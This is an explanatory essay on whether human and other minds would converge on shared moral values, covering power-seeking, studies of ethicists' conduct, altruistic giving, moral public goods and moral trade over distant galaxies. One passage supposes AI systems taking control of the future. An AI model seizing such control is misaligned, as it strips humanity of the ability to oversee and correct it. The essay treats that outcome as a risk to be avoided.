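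### The convergent morality thesis

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt is more hopeful about broad agreement. In a 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he proposed the "convergent morality thesis", that the extrapolated volitions of some non-tiny fraction of possible minds, including ours, would roughly coincide. This is a prediction about minds, so an anti-realist can accept it. Cotton-Barratt put his confidence at about 75%, up from 60% in a draft two years earlier, but said the figure didn't feel robust.

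He supports the thesis mainly because of how moral thinking seems to work among humans. People who reflect often reach conclusions and find arguments for them that would have persuaded their earlier selves. When clever people have thought about a question for longer than he has, he expects to move towards their views more than they would move towards his. If he had to give someone control of the universe, he would care less about their present moral opinions than about whether they would work hard to find out what was right. He has these intuitions more strongly about ethics than about art, though he trusts them less than he would in mathematics.

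One commenter replied that this shows only that humans share some moral assumptions and some ways of making progress, which may be far from enough for convergence. Conformity could also explain the overlap, and if it does, Cotton-Barratt would have no reason to expect agreement with societies that had never been in contact with his own. His evidence about distant cultures came mostly from reading past philosophers, who helped form the culture he reasons from, so his agreement with them is not independent evidence.

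Some of morality might also be useful for almost any purpose. Cotton-Barratt imagines one society that cares ultimately about paperclips and another that cares about staples. Both would probably forbid theft, because less theft would help each make more of what it values. An observer who compared their laws might think the two societies were converging, but they would never agree on whether to turn a galaxy into paperclips or staples. Human morality could likewise have a part that any society would work out and a part peculiar to humans. Cotton-Barratt suspects that much of our morality developed because it helped humans to multiply, but that reflective people have moved beyond that purpose.

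If he is right about that, he sees three ways things could go:

| Result of reflection | Cotton-Barratt's estimate |
|---|---|
| Each human ends up with significantly different values | 40% |
| Many humans agree, because of peculiarities that other minds lack | 15% |
| Humans agree on something more universal, which some aliens would share | 45% |

He gives a lower probability to agreement among humans alone because it requires something special about how similar human minds are to one another, compared with how similar they are to other minds. His estimates imply that if many humans converge, the odds are three to one that some aliens would converge with them. But these are one person's guesses, offered only "if forced", and the difference between 40% and 45% is not meaningful.

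The estimates are also hard to reconcile with his 75% confidence in the thesis, since only the last row clearly fulfils it. Part of the difference may come from a second route to agreement that he calls "convoluted". Minds that can never communicate might each work out what the others would want, and all adopt the same grand bargain. A commenter objected that this is a compromise between minds that failed to converge, and that minds with the same values would have nothing to trade. Cotton-Barratt answered that compromise and convergence might not be clearly distinct, because learning what others want could change what a mind comes to want. That can happen, but the bargain itself is still a compromise, since someone who leaves a galaxy wild only to keep a deal has not come to care about wilderness. Without the bargain, his confidence in convergence should probably be nearer 45%.

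### What could unite humans and nobody else?

Humans share some vague preferences, but a stronger reason to think that only humans would agree is that they also share much of the psychology with which they revise their preferences. Almost everyone feels sympathy, guilt, affection for children and resentment of cheats, and these emotions influence which arguments and stories change a person's mind. For example, an enslaved man's account of his life can turn a reader against slavery, while a mind without sympathy might take in the same facts and not change its view.

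Shared mental machinery could explain even agreement on one very specific answer. Two calculators with the same fault give the same wrong answer to a long sum, out of billions of possible answers. If human minds were as similar as those calculators, they could agree very precisely for reasons that would mean nothing to an alien.

A commenter in *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* expects a lot of human disagreement to disappear in this way. Catholicism and hedonistic utilitarianism have very different ideal futures. But the commenter thinks Catholicism is false, and that nobody could keep believing it without avoiding certain simple, true thoughts. A Catholic and a utilitarian might therefore want the same things after reflection. A Catholic would reject the commenter's premise. The example also depends on a belief about what exists, so it gives little guidance about people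 who accept the same facts and still disagree about whether consent makes killing permissible. The commenter concedes that people will disagree about how many moral disputes are like the one over Catholicism.

Human minds are also much less alike than two calculators. Some people feel hardly any sympathy or guilt. Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares, who expects the first advanced AI systems to have a tangle of conflicting drives. Soares thinks their eventual behaviour will depend on how they resolve those conflicts. Carlsmith points out that this describes people fairly well too. Real people start out with different attitudes, and in the urn model even two people with identical starting attitudes could drift far apart by chance.

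If social evolution would lead humans to agree, it might lead many aliens to agree with them too, which weakens the case for convergence among humans alone. Cooperation benefits many animals that live in groups and meet repeatedly, so natural selection could give aliens something like sympathy and a sense of fairness, just as it gave wings to birds, bats and insects separately. Only the more accidental features of human psychology, such as our tastes in music or food, would then separate us from them, and humans differ in those too.

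Conformity is a more promising source of human-only agreement, because humans influence one another and have had no contact with aliens. In a discussion of MacAskill's summary of the convergence essay, one reader compared humanity's morals to an oil tanker that a few people sincerely looking for the good could turn with a slow, steady tug. Moorhouse replied that bad ideas might spread better than good ones, even in a society of excellent reasoners. Influence could therefore lead humans to agree on a mistaken view.

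AI systems don't fit neatly into a division between humans and all other minds. Language models learn human moral concepts from an enormous amount of human writing, but they don't evolve or grow up as humans do. They might end up closer to us than any alien would, or they might agree with us about familiar cases and diverge wildly on new ones. The group that comes to agree could also be smaller than humanity. Forethought notes that someone could equally expect to converge only with her compatriots, followers of her religion, or people sufficiently similar to her.

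Even so, Cotton-Barratt's 15% may be too low. Many natural thresholds separate humans from everything else for simple reasons. For example, humans can have children with one another but not with chimpanzees, because chimpanzees aren't similar enough to us. Reflection could have many possible endpoints, with the one a mind reaches depending on where it starts. If all humans started close enough together to reach the same endpoint, and most aliens started elsewhere and reached others, humans would come to agree with one another but not with most aliens.

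### If nobody else will share your values, should you seek power?

A person who expects no convergence might decide that the future will be nearly worthless unless she controls it. Carlsmith argues that, by this reasoning, she could not trust her future self either, since a book or a love affair might change her values slightly, so she would have to become dictator at once.

Forethought uses rough numbers to explain why it rejects power-seeking as the main lesson. Suppose there is no convergence and you hold a billionth of the world's power. You might influence an important decision or trade with others, so the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if you had all the power. If you devote your life to gaining power and multiply your share by 100, the future is worth a millionth of that maximum, a gain of about one part in a million.

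Suppose convergence is broad, and take MacAskill's earlier figures of an 80% chance of survival and 10% of the best feasible value. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 gains 0.00001 × 0.1, which is also one part in a million. Raising the 10% by a millionth of the best feasible value gains 0.8 parts in a million. Forethought thinks that someone who devotes their life to the problem can do better than this, and so achieve more than the power-seeker. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, gives examples of such work, including spreading values that favour the search for truth and reducing the risk of the worst futures, though he thinks activities that serve several purposes probably do more good.

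Forethought asserts that one person can make this much difference but does not show it. If 20,000 people each raised humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000, and their efforts added up, survival would be certain. So only a small number of people can have that large an effect. But multiplying one's power by 100 is also rare, so the comparison is not obviously unfair.

The result depends much more on how powerful the person already is. Someone with a thousandth of the world's power who multiplied it by 100 would control a tenth of the total. If value were proportional to power, she would gain almost 10% of the maximum, roughly 100,000 times as much as the power-seeker in Forethought's example. Forethought admits in a footnote that the argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful. The argument is therefore least likely to deter the heads of governments and AI companies,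 who have the best opportunities to seize power. Forethought thinks they have other reasons not to.

The comparison also treats the two possibilities as about equally likely, and the best outcome as equally valuable in each. Using Cotton-Barratt's probabilities of 40% and 45% would hardly change the result. But if you thought no convergence was 100 times as likely as broad convergence, improving humanity's prospects would have to gain 100 times as much to match seeking power. MacAskill would give extra weight to broad convergence because he thinks he is much more likely to end up caring about what happens on a cosmic scale if it is true. If there is no convergence, he expects the values he reaches on reflection to stay closer to common sense. Forethought calls this reason much more debatable than the first.

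Cotton-Barratt also heavily discounts worlds in which everyone's values end up different. He thinks that in such a world the future is unlikely to be close to what he would ultimately want, even if humanity survives, and that he has little reason to prefer his own eventual values to another reasonable person's. A commenter answered that people's final values might still resemble their present ones, especially if those are partly selfish, so it could matter a great deal to them who prevailed. Trade might also give everyone most of what they wanted. In either case, the stakes could be high in a world without convergence.

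The commenter's last objection was that uncertainty about convergence is more like uncertainty about a distant digit of pi than about a coin toss. The digit has the same value everywhere, so a bad result here could not be offset by a good one elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt called this a great point. Decision theorists don't agree on how to weigh possibilities of this kind, so they don't agree on how much to discount worlds in which other people would never share one's values.

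Forethought's numbers also leave out the possibility that only humans would converge, which makes it risky to act as though convergence were broad. Someone who assumed broad convergence might not worry much about AI systems taking control, because she would expect them to find the right values eventually. If they took control and only humans converge, she would lose almost everything. In *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, Cotton-Barratt suggests building AI that helps humanity become wiser and cooperate, which would be useful whether or not other minds would agree with us. He also suggests that developers could try to align AI with the good itself. That is far more dangerous if an AI's idea of the good would never match ours, however long it reflected.

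## Would people act on the moral beliefs they reached?

Suppose that after a century with honest advisors, nearly everyone believes that the distant galaxies should hold as many flourishing lives as possible. Each person owns one galaxy and could use it that way or fill it with monuments to themselves. Full convergence requires them to act on what they believe. Whether they would do so depends partly on how moral beliefs connect to desires, which philosophers dispute, and partly on how people behave when acting morally requires a sacrifice, which researchers can measure.

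### Can someone believe an act is wrong and not care?

Internalists think that a moral belief necessarily gives the person who holds it some motivation to act on it. On this view, anyone who really believes that stealing is wrong will be more reluctant to steal, other things being equal. Externalists deny that the connection is necessary. They agree that most people who think stealing is wrong would rather not steal, but they attribute this to a separate desire, such as a wish to be good, which someone could lack.

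Philosophers test the two views on the amoralist, an imaginary person who sincerely says that cruelty is wrong, can explain why, and doesn't mind being cruel. Externalists find her easy to imagine. Internalists reply that she doesn't have the belief she claims to have, and that by "wrong" she means only what other people call wrong. In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith compares her to someone blind from birth who applies colour words correctly with the help of a machine. We can doubt that this person fully understands the word "red", and Smith thinks we can likewise doubt that the amoralist fully understands "wrong". He accepts that someone whose practical reasoning has failed, such as a person too depressed to care about anything, can believe an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

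If the galaxy owners all built their monuments without regret, an externalist could say that they agreed about ethics but didn't care, while an internalist would say that they never really held those moral beliefs. They would use the galaxies the same way in either case. Even if internalism is true, moral beliefs guarantee only some motivation, which a stronger desire can outweigh.

### Is it a fault to want whatever is right?

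Smith's main argument against externalism is about people who change their minds about what is right. Suppose a woman plans to vote for a libertarian party until a friend convinces her that it would be right to vote for the social democrats. If she is a good person, she will now want to vote for them. An internalist can say that the new belief brought the new desire with it. An externalist has to explain the new desire by one she already had, and the obvious candidate is a desire to do whatever is right, which is *de dicto* motivation.

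Smith objects that this misdescribes good people, who care directly about their children, their friends and fairness. Someone whose only basic moral concern was to do the right thing would care about her children because it was the right thing to do, and Smith calls this a fetish. Bernard Williams had made a related point about a man who can save his wife or another person in danger, but not both. Williams said the man has "one thought too many" if he needs to reflect that he is morally permitted to save his wife.

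The objection matters because full convergence requires *de dicto* motivation, so if Smith is right, convergence seems to require a moral defect. But his argument is strongest against a person who has no other moral motive. Most people could love their children and also want to do what is right, relying on the general desire only when affection fails or gives no guidance. A man who no longer loves his sick wife but nurses her because he thinks he should is not obviously a fetishist. Nobody has a natural affection for the possible inhabitants of an empty galaxy, so its owner may have little motive to consider them except the desire to do what is right.

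A more practical worry is that few people have this desire strongly. Forethought observes that people today don't act as if they were deeply ignorant about ethics and keen to learn more. They like various things, including their own power, and want more of them. If internalism is true, that might not matter much, because a good argument could give people new desires as it changed their beliefs, though they would first have to listen to it.

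### What if people would rather not know?

Someone who expects a moral belief to motivate him has a reason to avoid acquiring it. Forethought suggests that this may be why people dislike lectures about their duty to give to charity. If externalism is true, they can agree with the lecture and still give nothing. Aligned AI would not stop people from avoiding moral beliefs or from failing to act on them, and it could make avoidance easier. For example, a man who told his AI advisor never to mention the suffering of digital minds could live his whole life without hearing about it.

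Others might accept some reflection but not the open-ended kind. An environmentalist could ask her AI advisor for the best way to protect wild places and forbid it to question whether wild places matter. A religious believer could ask only for the best interpretation of scripture. Both would learn a great deal but couldn't reach a view that contradicted the belief they had protected.

People might also learn where open-ended reflection leads and decline to follow. In Forethought's example, you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of ethical thought you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger and would spend the money differently. Few people would cancel the present because of that suspicion. Forethought suspects that most people today would think the idea of reflecting on the good makes no sense, expect reflection to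 leave their views unchanged, or see the person they would become as an undesirable alien. Joe Carlsmith's original self had the same trouble with galaxy Joe and his mirrors.

A reflective self could explain its reasons, but Forethought doubts that this would help much. An argument that would persuade you after a million years of thought, with a far better mind, may not persuade you now. Forethought compares the task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The comparison is convincing if people must decide quickly. If they have centuries, an advisor could teach the priest about writing, then letters, then computers, and each step might seem reasonable to him, though he would still have to want to continue.

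Powerful people may be the least willing to reflect on their values. In the podcast episode *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), MacAskill said that someone with total power would be less likely to reflect well, because people tend to improve their values through dealing with others. The host, Robert Wiblin, added that people who gain influence stop getting the pushback that sharpens their ideas. An AI advisor could supply that pushback, but a dictator could switch the advisor off.

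### Do ethicists behave better than other professors?

The conduct of professional ethicists offers some evidence of how moral reflection affects people who are willing to engage in it. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compile 18 comparisons between ethicists and other academics, mostly philosophers in other fields. They checked voting records and unpaid conference fees, counted the cups audiences left behind, and sent professors emails that appeared to come from students.

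Schwitzgebel and Rust found no statistically significant difference between ethicists and other philosophers on 15 of the 18 measures. Ethicists answered 62% of the emails and other philosophers 59%. Of the library books that were off the shelf, 8.5% of the ethics books were missing, compared with 5.7% of the other philosophy books. When the researchers combined 17 of the measures with equal weight, ethicists fell short of the standard 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%.

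Most of these measures are poor tests of whether moral argument changes what people do, because people don't need a philosophical argument to know that they should, for example, take their rubbish home. Eating meat is a better test, since philosophers have argued about it at length and many have changed their minds. The figures come from a survey of 573 American professors.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors in other fields |
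|---|---|---|---|
| Think it is morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Report eating it at no meals in a week | 27% | 20% | 14% |

These percentages don't prove hypocrisy, because the 37% of ethicists who had eaten meat the evening before could all be among the 40% who saw nothing bad in it. But ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely than professors in other fields to condemn eating meat, and only eight points less likely to have eaten it the evening before. That eight-point gap could be due to chance. Ethicists were more likely to report eating no mammals at all, but this was one of many secondary results, and Schwitzgebel and Rust give it little weight.

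The results on charity are similar. Only 9% of ethicists said that a typical professor has no duty to give, compared with about a quarter of the other professors. Two-thirds of ethicists reported giving at least 3% of their income, more than other philosophers (42%) but about the same as professors in other fields (63%). The researchers also promised half the professors a $10 donation to charity for completing the survey. The promise did not change the response rate among ethicists, which was 59% either way, but it raised the rate among other philosophers from 59% to 67%.

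Schwitzgebel and Rust also measured how closely people's conduct matched their stated views. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average correlation was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for everyone else. Ethicists held stricter views than their colleagues but showed no sign of living by them more consistently.

In *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again expressed stricter views without behaving better overall, although in this sample they were more likely to be vegetarian.

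These comparisons can't show how the same people would have behaved if they had never studied ethics. Perhaps ethics attracts people who find it hard to be good, and years of study bring them up to average. To separate the effect of studying ethics from differences in who studies it, researchers need to give moral arguments to some people and not to others.

### Can a class on ethics change what people eat?

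In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The rest did the same with an article about giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer predicted that the meat class would lead students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel, who had studied ethics professors, expected no detectable change.

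They then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards the figure fell to 45% among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% among the others. The drop showed no sign of fading over the following weeks. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the same researchers report a similar experiment with 730 students. The share fell from 51% to 42% and stayed constant in a comparison group.

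In the first study, the researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. They found no difference between the groups, with 10% of each choosing a meal without meat. But only a third of the students used their vouchers, so this result is compatible with a difference of up to about six points in either direction.

A single class therefore seems to have had a real but small effect on conduct and a larger effect on opinions. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. But condemning factory-farmed meat was only weakly correlated (0.13) with buying less of it. Among the 133 students who made at least five larger purchases after the class, the researchers could identify only two clear vegetarians, one of whom had bought no meat before the class either.

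It is also unclear whether the arguments caused the effect. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians, and some told their students so. The share of students who called factory-farmed meat unethical ranged from 27% to 59% depending on who taught them. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he thought social influence had probably mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors thought reason might have played a larger part. The psychologist Nina Strohminger warned in the same article that another nudge might easily reverse the effect.

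Following the lesson on charity would have meant giving up more, and the lesson may have backfired. Students who read that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid such spending. They may have resented the argument, or learned how much Singer counts as a luxury, since his examples include spending $200 a month on restaurant meals.

These experiments suggest that moral reflection changes behavior in the expected direction when the sacrifice is small. Advanced technology could make many sacrifices smaller. A person who thinks factory farming is wrong would find it easy to stop supporting it if a machine could make an identical steak without a cow. People would find it hard to act on a moral belief when doing so still meant giving up something they wanted.

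### Would abundance make people generous?

Many people hope that greater wealth would resolve those cases. A tenth house adds hardly anything to a person's life, but saving a hundredth child from malaria matters as much as saving the first. So as people grow richer, they should run out of good ways to spend money on themselves and give the rest away, even if they care only slightly about others.

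Economists can express this hope in a formula. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is *a* ln(*c*) + *b g*, where *c* is what she spends on herself, *g* is what she gives away, and *a* and *b* measure how much she cares about each. Another dollar spent on herself adds *a*/*c*, which shrinks as *c* grows. Another dollar given away always adds *b*. The two are equal when *c* = *a*/*b*, so she spends everything on herself up to that amount and gives away every dollar beyond it. If *a*/*b* is $1 million, she gives away nothing when she has $1 million and 99.9% of her money when she has $1 billion.

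This result depends on her having no selfish wish that more resources would always satisfy further. Forethought lists several possible wishes of this kind. She might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000 copies. She might collect galaxies, or want a larger work of art than her rival has, in which case no size would be enough.

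If the formula includes one such wish, each dollar she spends on copies of herself adds *d*. She would then spend almost all of a cosmic fortune on whichever of her unlimited desires is strongest, even if the difference is small. If *d* is just 1% larger than *b*, she spends a little under $1 million on ordinary comforts and everything else on copies. She gives nothing, however rich she becomes, even though she cares about other people almost as much as about her copies. If *d* is 1% smaller than *b*, she makes no copies and, after paying for ordinary comforts, gives the rest away.

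In the last column of the table, people instead give a fixed share of what they have. This happens if giving also becomes less satisfying the more they give, so that *b g* becomes *b* ln(*g*).

| Wealth | Given with no unlimited selfish wish | Given with a slightly stronger unlimited selfish wish | Given by someone who always gives 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| $10 million | 90% | 0% | 6% |
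| $1 billion | 99.9% | 0% | 6% |
| $1 trillion | 99.9999% | 0% | 6% |

The 6% comes from Forethought's estimate of what billionaires give now. Their combined wealth is about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. They could give all of that income without becoming poorer.

On its own, this figure is weaker evidence against the hopeful model than it looks. A billionaire who gives away 6% of a $50 million income keeps $47 million. That may be all she wants to spend on herself each year, in which case she would give away 99.9% of a $50 billion income. Some billionaires also plan to give away most of their money when they die. It is more worrying that, according to Forethought, richer people today don't give a noticeably larger share of their wealth than others do, and within rich countries they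 may give a smaller one. This looks more like people giving a fixed share of their wealth than giving away everything beyond what they want to spend on themselves.

Forethought still expects people to spend a larger share of their resources altruistically in the future than they do now. That seems reasonable for anyone whose selfish wishes have limits. But technology will create new things for people to want for themselves, and someone who has run out of selfish uses for a galaxy may devote it to a mistaken ideology instead of asking what would be best.

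### Would patient people end up owning everything?

Even if most people stayed selfish, altruists might come to control most of the world's wealth. An altruist who wants to help people whenever they live has a reason to save and invest, because she can help more people later, while someone who cares mainly about his own pleasure in the near future will spend. The altruist may also have more children, if she thinks it good to create happy lives.

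Small differences in saving would be enough for altruists to eventually own most wealth. Suppose investments return 5% a year, altruists spend 1% of their wealth each year, and everyone else spends 4%. The altruists' wealth then grows by 4% a year and everyone else's by 1%. If altruists start with 1% of all wealth, they will own half of it after about 157 years and 99% after about 314.

But this process rewards patience rather than altruism. A man who expects to live for a million years could save as carefully as an altruist for his own future bliss, and so could a movement that wanted to cover the galaxy in shrines. An altruist who gave her money to people in need today would end up with less than either of them. Forethought adds that patience might be a mistake, since perhaps people should give less weight to the distant future.

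The process also takes time. If governments permanently divided up the galaxies within a few decades of building superintelligent AI, patient people would have had little chance to get ahead. Given the figures above, altruists would own only about 2.4% of all wealth after 30 years.

### What could a million slightly generous people do together?

People who care only a little about the good might still pay for it if they could act together. Suppose a million people each value a dollar spent on a shared moral goal, such as ending poverty, at a hundredth of a cent. None of them would give a dollar alone. But if they all give a dollar, the goal receives $1 million, which is worth $100 to each of them.

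The researcher Paul Christiano calls goals like this moral public goods. A public good, such as street lighting, benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Here the benefit is that something people care about has happened. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor argue that such goods could determine how people use distant galaxies they will never visit.

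Their argument answers the problem of unlimited selfish wishes. They imagine a million people who each own a galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", their name for something everyone values, such as a civilisation of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. Acting alone, each person would make simulations. If they all agree to make consensium instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much per galaxy, which is a thousand times better for them than one galaxy of simulations.

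In a second example, MacAskill and his co-authors suppose that the world has $100 trillion to spend, and that people want some basic goods for themselves and value simulations of themselves 5 billion times as much as consensium.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each deciding alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
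| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The people in the last row are no kinder than the ruler in the first. They buy consensium because each dollar a person contributes results in $10 billion of contributions in total. The change is also abrupt, since with fewer than 5 billion people in the agreement, all the money beyond basic goods would go to simulations.

This would make weak moral motivation far more valuable. If internalism is true, anyone who comes to share a moral belief has at least some desire to act on it, and in a large enough group even a tiny desire might be enough. The number of people who cared about the same thing would then matter more than how strongly they cared.

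The effect of coordination again depends on what people's desires are like. If everyone gives a fixed share of their money to moral causes, which Forethought thinks describes people's behavior today well, coordination doesn't increase total giving, because people give no more when each dollar achieves more.

Spreading wealth widely can even reduce giving if people don't coordinate. Suppose everyone has the formula *a* ln(*c*) + *b g* and a threshold of $1 million. One person who owns $1 trillion keeps $1 million and gives away the rest, but a million people who own $1 million each give nothing. If they coordinate, each dollar that one of them gives up adds $1 million to the total, so they give as much as the single owner would and keep only $1 each. That result is absurd, so people's concern for a distant goal probably doesn't grow in exact proportion to the money spent on it.

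### How could people stop one another from free-riding?

Each of the million people would do best by keeping their dollar while everyone else gave theirs. A woman who does this loses a hundredth of a cent of value and is a dollar richer. Since everyone can reason this way, the group may never raise the money.

One remedy is a contract that takes effect only if enough people sign. One stubborn or confused person can block a contract that requires everybody, but if it requires only 90%, most people can expect it to succeed or fail without them. If each of the other people has an independent 90% chance of signing, the chance that the woman's signature makes the difference is about 1 in 750. She would gain $89 in that case, so the chance is worth about 12 cents to her. But there is a roughly even chance that the contract would succeed without her, so signing also costs her about 50 cents on average,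 and she doesn't sign. Forethought finds that such contracts usually fail in large populations unless the gains are enormous.

Superintelligent AI could make contracts easy to write and enforce, but it might also create a new way to free-ride. If people could edit their own desires, someone who expected to be asked for money toward a shared goal could stop caring about it beforehand. She could then truthfully say that the contract wouldn't benefit her. This resembles the problem internalists face with people who avoid learning what they ought to do, except that she would be removing a motive she already had.

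MacAskill and his co-authors therefore think the best solution at present is taxation by a government that answers to many people. Citizens who would not give voluntarily may vote for a tax that everyone has to pay. But a minority must then pay for things it doesn't value. The authors are less hopeful about social pressure, which they think works best in groups of a few hundred or a few thousand.

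They also discuss a stranger possibility called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe may contain a vast number of other civilisations, including people who make decisions much as you do. Whether you give to a widely shared cause or keep your money, your choice is evidence that they will do the same. So you couldn't free-ride on them, and even a dictator would have a reason to contribute. But this works only for people who accept evidential decision theory, roughly the view that you should choose whatever you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. Many decision theorists reject it because your choice doesn't cause anyone else's.

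No matter how people coordinated, they would fund what they all valued, which might not be what is best. Forethought mentions that some groups might pool their resources to punish wrongdoers excessively. Humans might also fund societies of happy humans even if other kinds of minds could flourish more with the same resources. People may also prefer to cooperate with those most like themselves. For example, a nationalist who values his country's good a hundred times as much as the world's would gain ten times as much from an agreement with a billion compatriots as from one with all 10 billion people.

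## Could moral trade secure most value if only some people agree?

People who share a goal can pool their money to pay for it. People with different goals can also help one another if each side gives up things it cares little about in return for things it cares about a lot. Through such trades, a minority that had reached the correct moral view might secure most of what it valued without persuading anyone else.

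### Making deals with people who disagree

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Paul enjoys vegetarian food but doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty and gives about $100 a year. Without either changing the other's mind about ethics, they agree that Paul will stop eating meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Paul now raises several hundred dollars a year for the poor by giving up meat, which he will hardly miss, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

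Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since their donations would roughly cancel out, they agree to send all the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support. Both can gain even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two political donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause, so each should prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in their own campaign.

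Moral trade has seldom gone beyond private arrangements and deals between politicians. During the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely fought states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones so they could swap votes. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to pair donations to the Republicans with equal donations to the Democrats and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any exchanges, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law.

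Some people have less reason to trade than others. Consequentialists usually don't mind who brings about a good result, so they should welcome moral trades. A vegetarian who mainly thinks she herself must not eat meat gains less when someone else gives it up. But Ord argues that if she avoids meat because animals suffer, she should see some value in persuading others to avoid it too.

A moral trade improves the world by the standards of the people who make it, but not necessarily by anyone else's. If moral realism is true and nobody holds the correct view, everyone might welcome a trade that makes the world worse. Ord thinks this is unlikely because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. That is reassuring about poverty and cruelty, but less so about the use of distant galaxies if, as *No Easy Eutopia* claims, even people who are nearly right could lose most of the achievable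 value.

### Which obstacles could AI remove?

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is a lack of trust. Victoria needs to trust that Paul isn't eating bacon when she is away, and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord calls these factual and counterfactual trust. The two friends could check each other's receipts, or each could leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if they broke the agreement. But receipts can't show what Paul would have done without the deal, and he may not know himself.

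AI could make factual trust much easier. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to allow contracts that nobody can break, and to give people AI delegates that constantly look for worthwhile deals at very little cost. Enforceable contracts would be especially useful to consequentialists because, as Ord points out, most forms of consequentialism imply that they should not keep their side of a deal if nothing enforces it and breaking it wouldn't hurt their reputation.

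Distance could make trades hard to verify. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a case in which Earl, on Earth, agrees to create blissful minds if Andy runs copies of Earl in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl would find it hard to check that Andy was running the copies, and even an honest report would take about 2.5 million years to arrive. People could avoid some of this difficulty by bargaining before anyone leaves and sending AI systems with the first probes to enforce the terms. Forethought mostly has in mind this kind of early trade, in claims to places that nobody has reached yet.

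AI might also help with counterfactual trust by predicting what Paul would have done without the deal. A good enough prediction could expose someone who started eating meat only in the hope of being paid to stop. Ord worries that moral trade could create this perverse incentive. Threats exploit other people's values in a similar way and are far more dangerous.

AI would help less with choosing the default, meaning what happens if people don't trade. People accept a trade only if they prefer it to the default. For Victoria and Paul, the obvious default is to carry on as before. But nobody owns the distant galaxies, so people bargaining over them need some other way to determine what each side gets if the talks fail. Bargaining theorists call this outcome the disagreement point, and it may depend mostly on who is powerful.

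Sometimes no single option is better than the default for both sides, but a lottery is. Suppose two people can each do one unit of work alone or four units together, and each values the other's project a quarter as much as their own. If they work separately, each gets 1.25 units of value. Joining the other's project would give a person only 1, so neither will agree to it. But if they toss a coin and both work on the winner's project, each can expect 2.5. Ord also suggests side payments. For example, the person whose project they choose could donate to a charity the other prefers.

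### When both sides can have nearly everything

Ord doubts that moral trade could be worth as much as ordinary trade, which made cities and modern technology possible. Forethought is more optimistic because people's moral views may differ most about things abundant in space. In its central example, most people have common-sense values and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies, and both groups get almost everything they want.

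Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies. "Locals" care only about the home galaxy, while "expansionists" care equally about all 1,000. The two groups could split every galaxy in half, or the locals could take the whole home galaxy and leave the other 999 to the expansionists. The table shows what share of its ideal future each group achieves.

| | Locals | Expansionists |
|---|---|---|
| Each group takes half of every galaxy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
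| They trade | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Expansionists start with 1% of every galaxy | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| They make the same trade | 1.0 | 0.999 |

Both groups gain even when the expansionists start with 1% of everything. The locals gain only the remaining 1% of the home galaxy, but in exchange they give up galaxies that are worthless to them. The expansionists end up with almost 100 times what they started with.

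This result depends on the locals caring nothing about other galaxies. Suppose they instead put 99% of the weight on the home galaxy and 1% on the rest. If they start with 99% of everything, they would still gain from a deal that gave them all of the home galaxy and a tiny share of the others. But they would now want to keep as much of the others as possible, and the expansionists would gain from any deal that left them with more than their original 1%. The expansionists could therefore end up with anything from just over 1% to almost 99.9% of what they want, depending on how the two sides bargain.

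Locals might also object to what the expansionists do far away. If they objected to only a few things, such as torture, the expansionists could agree to avoid those without giving up much. A local who wanted every other galaxy left untouched would be much harder to satisfy, because she would in effect have linear values of her own.

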